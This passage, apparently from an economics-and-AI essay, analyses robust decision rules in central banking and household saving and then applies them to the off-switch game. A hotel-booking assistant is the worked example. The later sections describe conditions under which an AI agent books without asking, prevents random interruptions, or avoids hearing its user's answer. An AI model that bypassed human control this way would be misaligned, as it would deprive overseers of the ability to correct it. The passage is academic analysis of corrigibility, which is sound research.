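The numerator is the same for a mistake in either direction, but the denominator makes the loss larger when *ρ* is close to one, because each gap then lasts a long time and the bank repeats the same mistake period after period. Suppose *ρ* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. At the midpoint, *g* = 0.5, the avoidable part of the loss is 0.84*V* if *ρ* is 0.9 but only 0.16*V* if it is 0.1. A robust bank raises *g* to 0.66, which makes the avoidable loss 0.31*V* at both ends. A bank that considered every *ρ* in the range equally likely would raise *g* to 0.60. Again, most of the increase comes from the lopsided losses, and attention to the worst case adds the rest.

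Onatski and Stock give a related reason for the aggressive rules in the US model. One of the worst situations for a central bank is an economy that is unstable if left alone and barely responds to the interest rate. A bank that guards against this has to move the rate sharply, and it accepts extra volatility if the model turns out to be right.

Their results also depend heavily on how the doubt is described. The rules became less aggressive as they imposed more structure on the possible errors. When only the links between the two equations were in doubt, the best weights were 3.0 and 1.73, close to those of a trusting bank. When the errors were fixed over time, the weight on inflation that best protected the economy from instability fell towards 1. In a simplified version of the model where the bank doubted only how strongly output affects inflation, Onatski and Stock proved that every rule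 a trusting bank might choose could already withstand the largest errors that any rule could, so the bank would not need to change its policy.

When Onatski and Stock added moderate noise to the data on inflation and output, the robust rule's weight on inflation fell only slightly, from 6.41 to between 5.84 and 6.23. This was surprising because other economists had argued that a bank should respond less to a jump in inflation that might be a measurement error. Onatski and Stock suggest that the rule hardly changes because it is built around the worst models, and noise has little effect on which models those are.

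### Competing targets

In Giannoni's model, the bank dislikes swings in the interest rate as well as in inflation and output, so it normally offsets only part of each shock. It fears the slopes that make shocks do the most damage. Those slopes also make the interest rate more powerful, which alone would justify moving it less, but when shocks are as short-lived as those in the estimated model, the extra damage matters more. The bank therefore moves the rate more and lets less of each shock reach prices and output.

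This policy is less aggressive than the jump from 2.22 to 8.29 makes it look, because inflation varies much less under the robust rule, so the bank applies the larger weight to smaller movements. If the benchmark slopes are right, the robust rule raises the variance of the interest rate by about 41%, cuts that of inflation by two thirds, and raises the bank's total loss by 8%, from 2.28 to 2.46. With the worst slopes in the range, it reduces the loss by about the same proportion, from 3.30 to 3.02.

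Whether a policy counts as aggressive can depend on which target one looks at. Barlevy shows this with a central bank that cares equally about stabilizing inflation and output. Suppose a shock has pushed inflation two points above target. If each point of output the bank gives up lowers inflation by half a point, it does best to give up 0.8 points of output, which leaves inflation 1.6 points above target. Now suppose it fears that giving up a point of output might lower inflation by only a quarter of a point. Getting inflation down to 1.6 points above target could then require giving up 1.6 points of output. The robust bank plans for that possibility and brings inflation down only to 1.88 points above target. Its response to inflation is attenuated, but it stabilizes output more aggressively than before.

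Later work with forward-looking models has mostly confirmed the stronger response. Giannoni (2007), in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, adds doubt about the shocks to doubt about the slopes, and again finds that a stronger response to inflation and output is likely. Uncertainty may also make the best interest rate depend more on its own past. Grasso and Traficante also suppose that the bank measures the economy's potential output badly. The robust response to inflation generally becomes stronger still, but its direction is less certain. A bank that cares a great deal about output and has little confidence in its estimate of potential output may mistake a rise in demand for a rise in potential output, and so cut the interest rate when a better-informed bank would raise it.

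### Slow drifts and business cycles

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, trace much of the aggressiveness to the fear that inflation will slowly drift out of control. They use the same US model as Onatski and Stock, in which inflation persists unless the bank fights it, and a period of excess demand can leave it higher for many years. The data provide little information about how large this long-lasting component is, so a bank that guards against the worst case must respond strongly to prevent such a drift.

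Onatski and Williams warn against robust rules that ignore where the model's errors come from. Like Hansen and Sargent, they first let the shocks take any form. They computed the rule that best withstands very large shocks of this kind, which had weights of 3.10 on inflation and 1.41 on output. They then re-estimated the model with one extra lag in some of its terms and changed its coefficients by amounts well within the statistical error, inside a 20% confidence region. In the changed model, the rule made the economy unstable, while a version of Taylor's original rule kept it stable everywhere in a 60% region. Onatski and Williams chose the timing of the rules to sharpen this contrast, so the result shows that a robust rule can fail this way, but not that it usually does. The rule failed because it was designed only against shocks and ignored uncertainty about how strongly the interest rate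 affects the economy. When the bank is unsure of that effect, a large response magnifies its error, as in Brainard's model.

For their main results, they estimated how large the model's errors might be and found the best Taylor rules under several assumptions. When they assumed the model was correct, the best weights were 2.1 on inflation and 1.2 on output. When they averaged over possible errors and assumed little about them in advance, the weights fell to 1.75 and 0.25, in line with Brainard. When they used prior beliefs that made an unstable economy unlikely, the weights rose to 2.75 and 1.25. The worst-case rule under those prior beliefs had weights of 2.0 and 1.0, close to the best weights when the model was assumed correct.

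They then allowed errors only in movements lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle. The worst-case weights fell to 1.5 and 0.5, the values Taylor had proposed, and the largest possible loss dropped from 79.1 to 27.9. The averaging rules changed much less because slow drifts had never had much weight in them.

Onatski and Williams leave out the slow movements for two reasons. The model describes short-run fluctuations and was never meant to explain decades of inflation, and their own method overstates the uncertainty at very low frequencies. Both are good reasons to distrust the size of the earlier coefficients, but they do not show that the fear is misplaced. A central bank that worries mainly about another long inflation would, by leaving out slow movements, ignore the risk it wants protection from. Onatski and Williams identify which losses lead to the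 aggressive rules, but each bank still has to judge whether those losses are plausible.

The weights also depend on the source of the uncertainty. With averaging, doubt about the model's coefficients and lags alone lowered the weights to 1.44 and 0.55. Doubt about whether shocks come in runs left them almost unchanged, and doubt about the quality of current data raised the weight on inflation to 3.12.

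In *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, Dück and Verona (2023) use many more models and find that model uncertainty calls for more cautious policy. They look for simple rules that perform well across a set of 29 models of the US economy and a set of nine models of the euro area. A central bank that wants to stabilise inflation and output growth at particular frequencies should respond less to inflation than one that cares about total volatility, and less still if it does not know which model is right. This kind of doubt differs from Sargent's or Giannoni's. The bank wants a compromise between models that other economists have already written down, while a robust bank in Hansen and Sargent's sense fears unknown models close to a single benchmark. The result therefore does not contradict theirs, but it weakens any general claim that model uncertainty makes policy aggressive.

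### Households that distrust their income forecasts

A household that fears its income forecast is wrong may show caution by saving more, but in standard theory uncertainty about income does not always increase saving. It does so if the extra utility from one more dollar rises faster and faster as consumption falls, because bad years then weigh more heavily than good ones. With quadratic utility, the extra utility changes at a constant rate, so good and bad years cancel and the household saves as if its expected income were certain.

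Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, found that a robust household saves more even with quadratic utility. The QuantEcon lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* works through the argument. The household's imaginary opponent shifts average income so that bad news about income is followed by more bad news, but does not make income more variable around its average. This resembles the worst case in Sargent's central bank model, where shocks also last longer than in the benchmark. The bank responds by moving its interest rate more, while the household responds by spending less.

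Someone who sees only what the household spends and invests cannot tell that it is distrustful. A discount factor measures how much weight a household gives to next period's utility relative to this period's, so a patient household has a high one and saves more. Hansen and colleagues proved that, within limits, distrust has exactly the same effect on consumption and investment as greater patience. Let *β* be the discount factor of a household that trusts its forecast, and suppose that the interest rate just offsets its impatience, so that it plans level consumption. A household with distrust *σ* makes the same choices if its discount factor is

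*β* + *σα*²*β*/(1 − *β*),

where *α*² is the variance of the changes in consumption that news about income causes. Since *σ* is negative, the distrustful household must be less patient, and its impatience cancels its extra saving.

In QuantEcon's example, *β* is 0.95 and *α*² is about 0.0227, nearly all of it from permanent changes in income. With *σ* = −0.05, a distrustful household needs a discount factor of about 0.928 to behave like the trusting one. If its discount factor and the interest rate instead stay at their original values, it behaves like a trusting household with a discount factor of about 0.967. Both cases describe the same extra saving.

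Hansen and colleagues fitted their model to US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996, but because of this equivalence, no amount of such data can separate *σ* from *β*. The equivalence covers only quantities, so economists have also looked for signs of distrust in asset prices, including the puzzlingly large premium that investors earn on shares.

### Where the large losses lie

In all of these models, distrust moves the decision maker towards policies that limit its largest losses. A central bank adjusts its policy less if those losses come from an instrument that is too strong, and more if they come from a shock that lasts or an instrument that is too weak. It does nothing at all when any action could backfire and the loss from doing nothing is known.

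The assistant in the hotel example is in that position, but a change in the stakes can reverse its choice. Suppose Alice will be stranded if she wants the room and has no booking, which is worth −100 to her, while the other values stay the same. If *p* is again the probability that she wants the room, booking is still worth 100*p* − 40, but not booking is now worth −100*p*. An assistant that trusts a benchmark of *p* = 0.15 compares −25 with −15 and doesn't book. An assistant that takes seriously every probability from 0.05 to 0.5 compares the worst cases, −35 for booking and −50 for not booking, so its distrust of the benchmark leads it to book the room.

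## Why would an agent unsure of its objective defer?

A robust assistant that can only book the hotel or stay off never finds out what Alice wants, whereas Russell's claim is about a machine that can. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let that person switch it off, and that in general it will defer to human control. He explains why in his slides for the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017). A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is unsure of its objective can leave the switch alone, because the human will press it only if that leads to a better outcome.

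It would be easy to conclude that uncertainty about the objective makes a machine cautious. On its own, it does nothing of the kind.

### Uncertainty that averages out

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility but doesn't know its reward function, which specifies how good each situation is, and can never learn more about it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its best policy is the one it would follow if the average of the possible reward functions were certainly correct. A policy determines how often, on average, the agent will be in each situation, and this doesn't depend on how good the situations are. Let *w*(*s*) be the expected number of visits to situation *s*, with later visits counting for less, and let *R*(*s*) be the reward there. The policy is worth

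sum over *s* of *w*(*s*)*R*(*s*),

and its expected value, when *R* is unknown, is the sum of *w*(*s*)E[*R*(*s*)]. The spread of possible rewards drops out, and only the average matters.

In the hotel example, the room is worth 20 to Alice on average. An assistant that can only book or stay off will book, just as it would if it knew the room was worth exactly 20. It would also book if the room were equally likely to be worth +1,040 or −1,000 to her, because the average is still 20.

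A central bank that is unsure of its target behaves in the same way. Suppose it knows that *k* is 1 but doesn't know whether the public would be better off with inflation at 2% or at 4%, and considers the two equally likely. If it brings inflation to *y*, its expected loss is

½(*y* − 2)² + ½(*y* − 4)² = (*y* − 3)² + 1.

The bank should aim for 3% and close the whole gap, because its doubt about the target adds 1 to the expected loss whatever it does. But in Brainard's model, doubt about the instrument's effect adds a loss that grows with the size of the response, so his bank closes only part of the gap.

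Russell acknowledges that averaging over possible rewards works only while the agent can't learn more about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the agent can learn more from an off switch if the person who presses it has a reason to do so.

### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general model that Russell now calls an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward function is determined by *θ*, a number or list of numbers. The human knows *θ*, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution as it watches her act. The paper's title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that adopted the reward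 function it inferred from watching a coffee drinker might start to want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game wants the human to have coffee.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*, and the robot considers every *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot saw nothing beforehand, it would act on the average *θ* of one half and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. If it first sees the human make two of whichever item she values more, it learns which half of the range contains *θ*. It then acts on an average of one quarter or three quarters and makes 90 of the item she made, worth 67.5 on average.

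The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, so neither player needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn. If *θ* is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that *θ* is near 0.5, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

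### The value of waiting

The off-switch game reduces this model to one proposed act with an unknown utility *U* for the human. The robot can act without asking, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the act and wait, which yields *U* if the human allows it and 0 if she doesn't. Disabling the switch counts as acting without asking, since in both cases the human can't intervene.

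Suppose the human knows *U* and is rational, so she allows the act when *U* is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. The payoff from waiting is then the larger of *U* and 0, and its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in the first of their two theorems about the game.

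The proof also gives the size of the robot's incentive to wait. Waiting avoids the harm that acting would cause when *U* is negative, and it keeps the benefit that switching off would lose when *U* is positive. The incentive is the smaller of these two amounts.

For the hotel, waiting is worth

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36,

compared with 20 for booking and 0 for switching off. The incentive to wait is 16, which is the 0.4 chance of an unwanted booking multiplied by the 40 it would cost Alice. In Russell's original version, waiting is worth 18 and booking 10.

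The incentive to defer shrinks as the assistant grows more confident, but it reaches zero only at certainty. Neth gives the example of a booking equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so Alice has a 90% chance of wanting it. Waiting is worth 40.5, and booking immediately is worth 40. In the two-outcome hotel example, the incentive is 40(1 − *p*) whenever booking is better than switching off. At *p* = 0.99 it is only 0.4, so the assistant should book without asking if Alice would find the question even slightly annoying. At *p* = 0.6, it should do so only if the interruption would make her worse off by more than 16.

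Under some other proposals for controllable machines, the machine may have an incentive to be switched off. An assistant that waits also avoids this fault. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and lists three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks the shutdown mechanism nor forces its activation, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. If Alice is rational and fully informed, the waiting assistant meets all three, because it leaves the switch to her and books the room if she agrees. The guarantee depends on Alice's knowledge and honesty. It fails when Neth drops the assumption that her answers are always accurate, and when Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that she knows everything the machine knows in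 *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024).

### Looking before leaping

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize the theorem as "look before you leap if looking is free". The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, though Janina Hosiasson had proved a similar result in 1931.

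Suppose an observation will have one of several results *e*, with probabilities *P*(*e*). Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result. Someone who doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. Good's theorem is the inequality

sum over *e* of *P*(*e*) max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*)],

where *u*(*a*) is the utility of act *a*. To prove it, take the act that is best without looking. For each result, the best act given that result is at least as good as this one, so the average over results is at least as good too. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that could choose the best tax regime separately for each state would raise total income at least as much as one that had to apply a single regime to the whole country.

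In the hotel example, the two results are Alice's yes and her no. If she says yes, the best act is to book, which is worth 60. If she says no, the best act is to stay off, which is worth 0. The average is 36 again.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule, and that looking doesn't itself lower its utility or change anything that affects how well the acts turn out. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for sensible people whose observations are inexact. Their example is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if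 the position is even. If the position is in fact even, the glance leads her to bet on odd instead. She loses either way, so she would have done better not to look. The example depends on a disputed view of evidence, according to which she can't work out the exact position from what the glance taught her.

Ahmed and Salow conclude that the better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Waiting does this because Alice's decision takes effect whatever the assistant concludes from it, so the booking goes ahead only if the answer to "is this good for Alice?" is yes. This holds even if the assistant updates its probabilities incorrectly after she answers.

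The assistant has no reason to defer if the switch has no connection with Alice's interests. Suppose that lightning or a faulty circuit switches the assistant off 40% of the time, whether or not Alice wants the room. The booking goes ahead as often as it would with a rational Alice, but waiting is now worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 instead of 36. The 24-point difference comes entirely from Alice saying no in the right cases. Because booking at once is worth 20, an assistant that expects random interruptions has an incentive to prevent them.

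### A human who makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between the rational Alice and the lightning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that *U* is positive, the average of *U* when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. The reduction is exact only if, within each case, the human is no more careful when more is at stake. This condition holds for the hotel because it has only one possible gain and one possible loss.

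Let *r* be the probability that Alice gives the right answer, whether or not she wants the room. Waiting is worth 36*r* − 16(1 − *r*), which exceeds 20 if *r* is above 0.69. An assistant that puts the probability of a welcome booking at 0.95 compares 57*r* − 2(1 − *r*) with 55, so it waits only if *r* is above 0.966. So the more confident the assistant is, the more reliable Alice has to be before it will defer to her.

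The second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers beliefs that follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an act worth *U*. Waiting is then worth E[*π*(*U*)*U*], which can be split into two parts:

E[*π*(*U*)*U*] = *μ*E[*π*(*U*)] + E[(*U* − *μ*)*π*(*U*)].

The first part is the value of waiting if the human allowed the act equally often but at random. The second is the covariance between her decision and the act's utility, which is positive if she tends to allow better acts more often. If the utility is normally distributed with density *f*, then *σ*²*f*′(*u*) = −(*u* − *μ*)*f*(*u*), and integration by parts turns the covariance into *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)]. Here *π*′ is the slope of the human's policy, which measures how much more likely she is to allow the act when it is worth slightly more.

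To find the incentive, subtract the value of the robot's best alternative. If *μ* is positive, that is to act, worth *μ*, and the difference is *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − *μ*(1 − E[*π*(*U*)]). If *μ* is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, worth 0, and the difference is *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|E[*π*(*U*)]. In both cases, |*μ*| is multiplied by the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction. Therefore

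incentive to wait = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(correction).

The last term is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to the truth. Each correction would then give up |*μ*| on average, so letting the human overrule the robot loses more when the robot's guess strongly favors one choice. The other term is the gain from the human's knowledge, which is large only if the robot has much to learn and her decisions respond to the truth. If the slope is negative on average, because she tends to refuse good acts and allow bad ones, the robot should never wait.

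Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake:

*π*(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)).

Alice is rational when *β* is near zero, and when it is very large she accepts about half the time, whatever the room is worth. If *β* is 20, she accepts a room worth 60 to her 95% of the time and a room worth 20 only 73% of the time, and she mistakenly accepts one worth −40 about 12% of the time. The table shows what happens when the assistant's best estimate is 20 and its uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation *σ*, falls.

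| *σ* | Variance × average slope | Mean × probability of correction | Incentive to wait | Incentive if Alice never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 6.1 | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.4 | −5.2 | less than 0.0001 |

If Alice never makes mistakes, the assistant's incentive to defer falls towards zero because it has less and less to learn from her. The incentive turns negative if she sometimes errs, because her mistakes can still do harm when her knowledge no longer helps, so the assistant books without asking. An assistant that is certain of the room's value will wait only if it expects her never to make a mistake.

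Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, using the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a problem with its driving or respond sensibly to one. The researchers write that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Few people would disagree about the toddler, but the formula also applies to an adult whose judgement the machine underrates, or to a machine that is more certain than it should be.

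A designer might try to prevent this by making the robot extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test the idea in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants before it chooses. If the designer makes the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is, the robot becomes more uncertain and more willing to wait. But it also makes worse use of what it knows, and it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is greater when the robot has several acts to choose from, because a robot that ignores its evidence will often propose the wrong one, and the human can only accept or refuse it.

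### Information without aversion

The assistant in the off-switch game weighs a gain of 60 and a loss of 40 by their probabilities, with no extra weight on bad outcomes, and it fully accepts the benchmark probability of 0.6. It still prefers waiting by 16 points because it can learn from Alice's answer whether booking is good or bad, not because it distrusts the 0.6.

Uncertainty about facts, rather than tastes, can also give an agent reason to defer. If the assistant's only doubt is whether the hotel is quiet, and Alice knows the answer, waiting is again worth 36 and booking 20. Brainard's central bank would also gain from asking someone who knew its *k*. Suppose *k* is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives the average of 1 and variance of 0.25 from his example. Without further information, the bank's best policy is to raise the interest rate by 1.6 points, for an expected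 loss of 0.8. If an adviser could first tell it the true *k*, it would raise the rate by either 4 points or 1.33, and the loss would be zero. The bank attenuates its response only because it must act before it knows *k*.

An ambiguity-averse agent can't rely on the same argument. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules for such agents. The assistant that considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.8 has imprecise beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would want to hear Alice's answer.

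## Would a worst-case agent leave the off switch alone?

An assistant that uses maxmin expected utility might prefer not to learn from Alice, but waiting also lets her decide, and that could be worth something to it. The hotel example can show when it would wait. The values are still 60 for a room Alice wants, −40 for one she doesn't and 0 for being switched off, but the assistant now has only a range for *p*, the probability that she wants the room.

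### If Alice never makes mistakes

If Alice is always right, waiting for her is never worse than acting or switching off, whether or not she wants the room, so waiting dominates both. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility and the multiplier rule never rank an option below one that it dominates. An assistant that uses any of these rules therefore has no reason to bypass this Alice, whether or not it is averse to ambiguity.

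Suppose the assistant considers every *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 possible. The worst cases are −10 for acting, 0 for switching off and 0.3 × 60 = 18 for waiting, so it waits.

Distrust does affect how much the assistant gains by waiting instead of taking its next best option. An assistant that trusts the benchmark of 0.6 gains 16. If its range extends down to 0.5, it gains 20, because waiting is worth 30 and acting is worth 10. The gain reaches 24 when the range extends down to 0.4, then falls to 18 at 0.3 and 12 at 0.2. Mild distrust increases the gain because it makes acting look worse, but severe distrust reduces it because Alice then seems unlikely to want the room. If the range extends to zero, waiting and switching off are both worth 0, and the assistant might switch itself off without consulting her.

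### If Alice might make mistakes

Let *e* be the probability that Alice gives the wrong answer, and suppose it is the same whether or not she wants the room. If the assistant must do as she says, waiting is worth

60*p*(1 − *e*) − 40(1 − *p*)*e*.

This rises with *p* and falls with *e*, so the worst case combines the lowest *p* with the highest *e*.

Suppose again that *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and that *e* could be anything up to 0.5, where Alice's answer is no better than a coin toss. In the worst case, waiting is now worth 9 − 14 = −5, acting is still worth −10, and switching off is worth 0, so the assistant switches itself off instead of deferring to Alice. It would wait if it were sure that her error rate was below about 0.39, the point where 18(1 − *e*) equals 28*e*. An expected-utility assistant that put *p* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.25 would value waiting at 23 and acting at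 20, so it would ask her.

It can also replace deference with action. Suppose the assistant is fairly confident that Alice wants the room, with *p* between 0.85 and 0.95, and thinks she makes mistakes at most 20% of the time. Acting is worth at least 45. The worst case of waiting is

60 × 0.85 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 39.6,

so the assistant books without asking. An expected-utility assistant with *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05 would value waiting at 51.1 and acting at 50, so it would wait. This assistant's margin is small, and it too would book without asking if it put Alice's error rate above about 0.07.

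The maxmin assistant has two doubts here, and they have opposite effects:

| What the assistant doubts | Acting | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: *p* = 0.9, *e* = 0.05 | 50 | 51.1 | Waits |
| Only what Alice wants: *p* from 0.85 to 0.95 | 45 | 48.2 | Waits |
| Only her reliability: *e* up to 0.2 | 50 | 42.4 | Acts |
| Both | 45 | 39.6 | Acts |

Ambiguity about what Alice wants nearly triples the gain from waiting, from 1.1 to about 3.2, because it lowers the value of acting more than the value of waiting. Ambiguity about her reliability lowers only the value of waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The hotel example shows that this uncertainty is not sufficient, because a worst-case agent can be too uncertain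 about Alice's reliability to leave the switch alone.

### If being off is costly

A cautious assistant that can't rely on Alice may still be harmless if it switches itself off, but it does so only if being off looks safe. Suppose having no booking leaves Alice 15 worse off whether or not she likes this hotel, because she would have to search for another one. Let *p* again range from 0.3 to 0.8 and *e* up to 0.5. Acting is still worth −10 in the worst case, and being off is worth −15. In the worst case for waiting, Alice's answer is a coin toss, so waiting is worth the average of the other two, −12.5. The assistant now books the room without asking, although it has learned nothing new about Alice's wishes or her reliability.

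| Range of *p* | Highest *e* | Acting | Waiting | Off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | −10 | 18 | 0 | Waits |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 | 0 | Switches off |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.2 | 45 | 39.6 | 0 | Acts |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 | −10 | −12.5 | −15 | Acts |

In the original game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off to 0 "without loss of generality". This is harmless for an expected-utility agent, whose choice depends only on how much better or worse acting is than being off. For a maxmin agent, it is harmless only if being off has the same value in every state. In the earlier example, being stranded is worth −100 to Alice, which happens if she wants the room and has no booking, and the probability *p* that she wants it ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. If the assistant can't ask her, its worst case is −35 if it books and −50 if it doesn't, so it books. If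 values are instead measured relative to being off, booking is worth +160 if she wants the room and −40 if she doesn't. The worst case for booking is then −30, while being off is worth 0, so under the same rule the assistant stays off.

In the stranded example, ambiguity aversion does make the assistant ask if Alice answers at random. Waiting for her answer is then worth −20 whether or not she wants the room, because the average of 60 and −100 is the same as the average of −40 and 0. That is better than the worst case of either booking or not booking, so the assistant waits. But it values her answer only as a hedge and would be just as willing to let a coin decide, like the player in Ellsberg's example who tosses a coin to choose a colour.

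### When hearing the answer makes things worse

In each row of the last table, the same *p* and *e* are the worst for every option, so an expected-utility assistant that firmly believed those values would make the same choices. *Ambiguous Business Cycles* (Ilut and Schneider, 2011) uses the same idea to solve models of the whole economy. In these models, an agent that is unsure which of a set of beliefs is right chooses as if it held the worst of them. Someone who watched the maxmin assistant make one of the choices in the table could therefore mistake it for an expected-utility assistant with pessimistic beliefs.

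They behave differently if the assistant may hear Alice's answer and then ignore it. The assistant in the earlier example puts *p* between 0.85 and 0.95 and *e* at no more than 0.2. For an expected-utility assistant that believed the worst of these values, 0.85 and 0.2, listening to Alice would be worth 45, the same as booking at once. If she said no, it would still think there was a 59% chance that she wanted the room, and it would book anyway.

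The maxmin assistant updates every distribution in its set. Before Alice answers, the worst case is that she makes many mistakes, but once she has said no, it is that she never makes any. In that case she certainly doesn't want the room, and booking it is worth −40, so the assistant stays off. If it can foresee that listening will lead it to follow her answer, it values listening at 39.6. It would accept a loss of up to 5.4 to avoid hearing an answer that it would be free to ignore.

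A simpler example separates this effect from doubts about what Alice wants. Suppose a fair coin determines whether booking is worth 60 or −40 to her. Booking is worth 10 on average, and the assistant does not doubt these odds. Alice knows how the coin landed, but her answer passes through software that may reverse it. The software reports her answer correctly with probability *a*, and the assistant knows only that *a* is between 0 and 1.

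The probability that booking is good is *a* if the software reports a yes and 1 − *a* if it reports a no. Either probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so booking has a worst case of −40 and the assistant stays off, which is worth 0. Either answer therefore cuts the value of the assistant's choice from 10 to 0. Statisticians call this dilation: new evidence widens the range of probabilities. Even if the assistant knows that *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, either answer lowers the worst case of booking to −20, and the assistant again stays off.

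*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people react this way. In it, 91 Princeton undergraduates valued bets that paid $20 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. The students then saw a message about the colour. A draw from a bag with an unknown mix of chips determined whether the message was true. Under the usual ways of updating a set of distributions, anyone averse to ambiguity should lower their valuation after either message. But of the 35 students classed as ambiguity averse, 57% did not change their valuation and only 31% lowered it. About half put no value on the message, and 37% put a negative value on it.

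The sample is small, but the result makes it doubtful that dilation describes most people. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the students may have updated in some other way, or chosen to ignore messages that could only make their bets look worse. Ignoring the message protects a gambler from dilation, but it would be less reassuring in an assistant, which would then book the room whatever Alice said.

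Dilation also doesn't affect every robust decision maker. A multiplier assistant with a single benchmark ranks its options as an expected-utility maximiser with extra risk aversion would, so Good's theorem applies to it as long as it updates the benchmark in the standard way. Suppose its benchmark is *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, with a penalty of *θ* = 50 for departures from them. It values acting at about 35.3 and waiting at about 44.7, even if waiting means it must follow Alice's answer. Its gain from waiting is 9.4, compared with 1.1 for an assistant that fully trusts the same numbers. It would switch itself off instead of waiting only if *θ* were below about 8. The multiplier assistant is more willing to ask than the maxmin assistant because a mistaken yes is very unlikely under its benchmark, and large departures from the benchmark are penalised. The maxmin assistant considers every error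 rate up to 20%, with no penalty for the extreme ones.

### Must the assistant follow the answer?

Neth gives two arguments that agents uncertain about our preferences may not defer to us. The first is that such agents may not value learning. Neth doubts that AI agents will always maximise expected utility or be certain to update by conditionalization, as Good's theorem requires. The second argument concerns misleading signals.

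Neth's examples include agents with imprecise probabilities and agents that give extra weight to the worst consequences of their acts. The latter may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Neth also argues that even an agent that tries to maximise expected utility shouldn't be certain how it will update, because exact conditionalization can require an impractical amount of computation and any physical machine may malfunction. An agent that gives some probability to updating badly can have a good reason to refuse free information.

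One reply is that designers should avoid decision rules that make an agent refuse information. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but points out that many people are themselves averse to risk and ambiguity, and might want a machine acting for them to share that attitude.

Neth distinguishes a reply that takes effect automatically from one the agent may ignore, and whether this argument applies depends on which kind Alice's reply is. If her reply takes effect automatically, the agent might refuse to ask because the reply could be wrong. If the agent may ignore her reply, it might refuse to ask because hearing the reply could lead it to make a worse choice.

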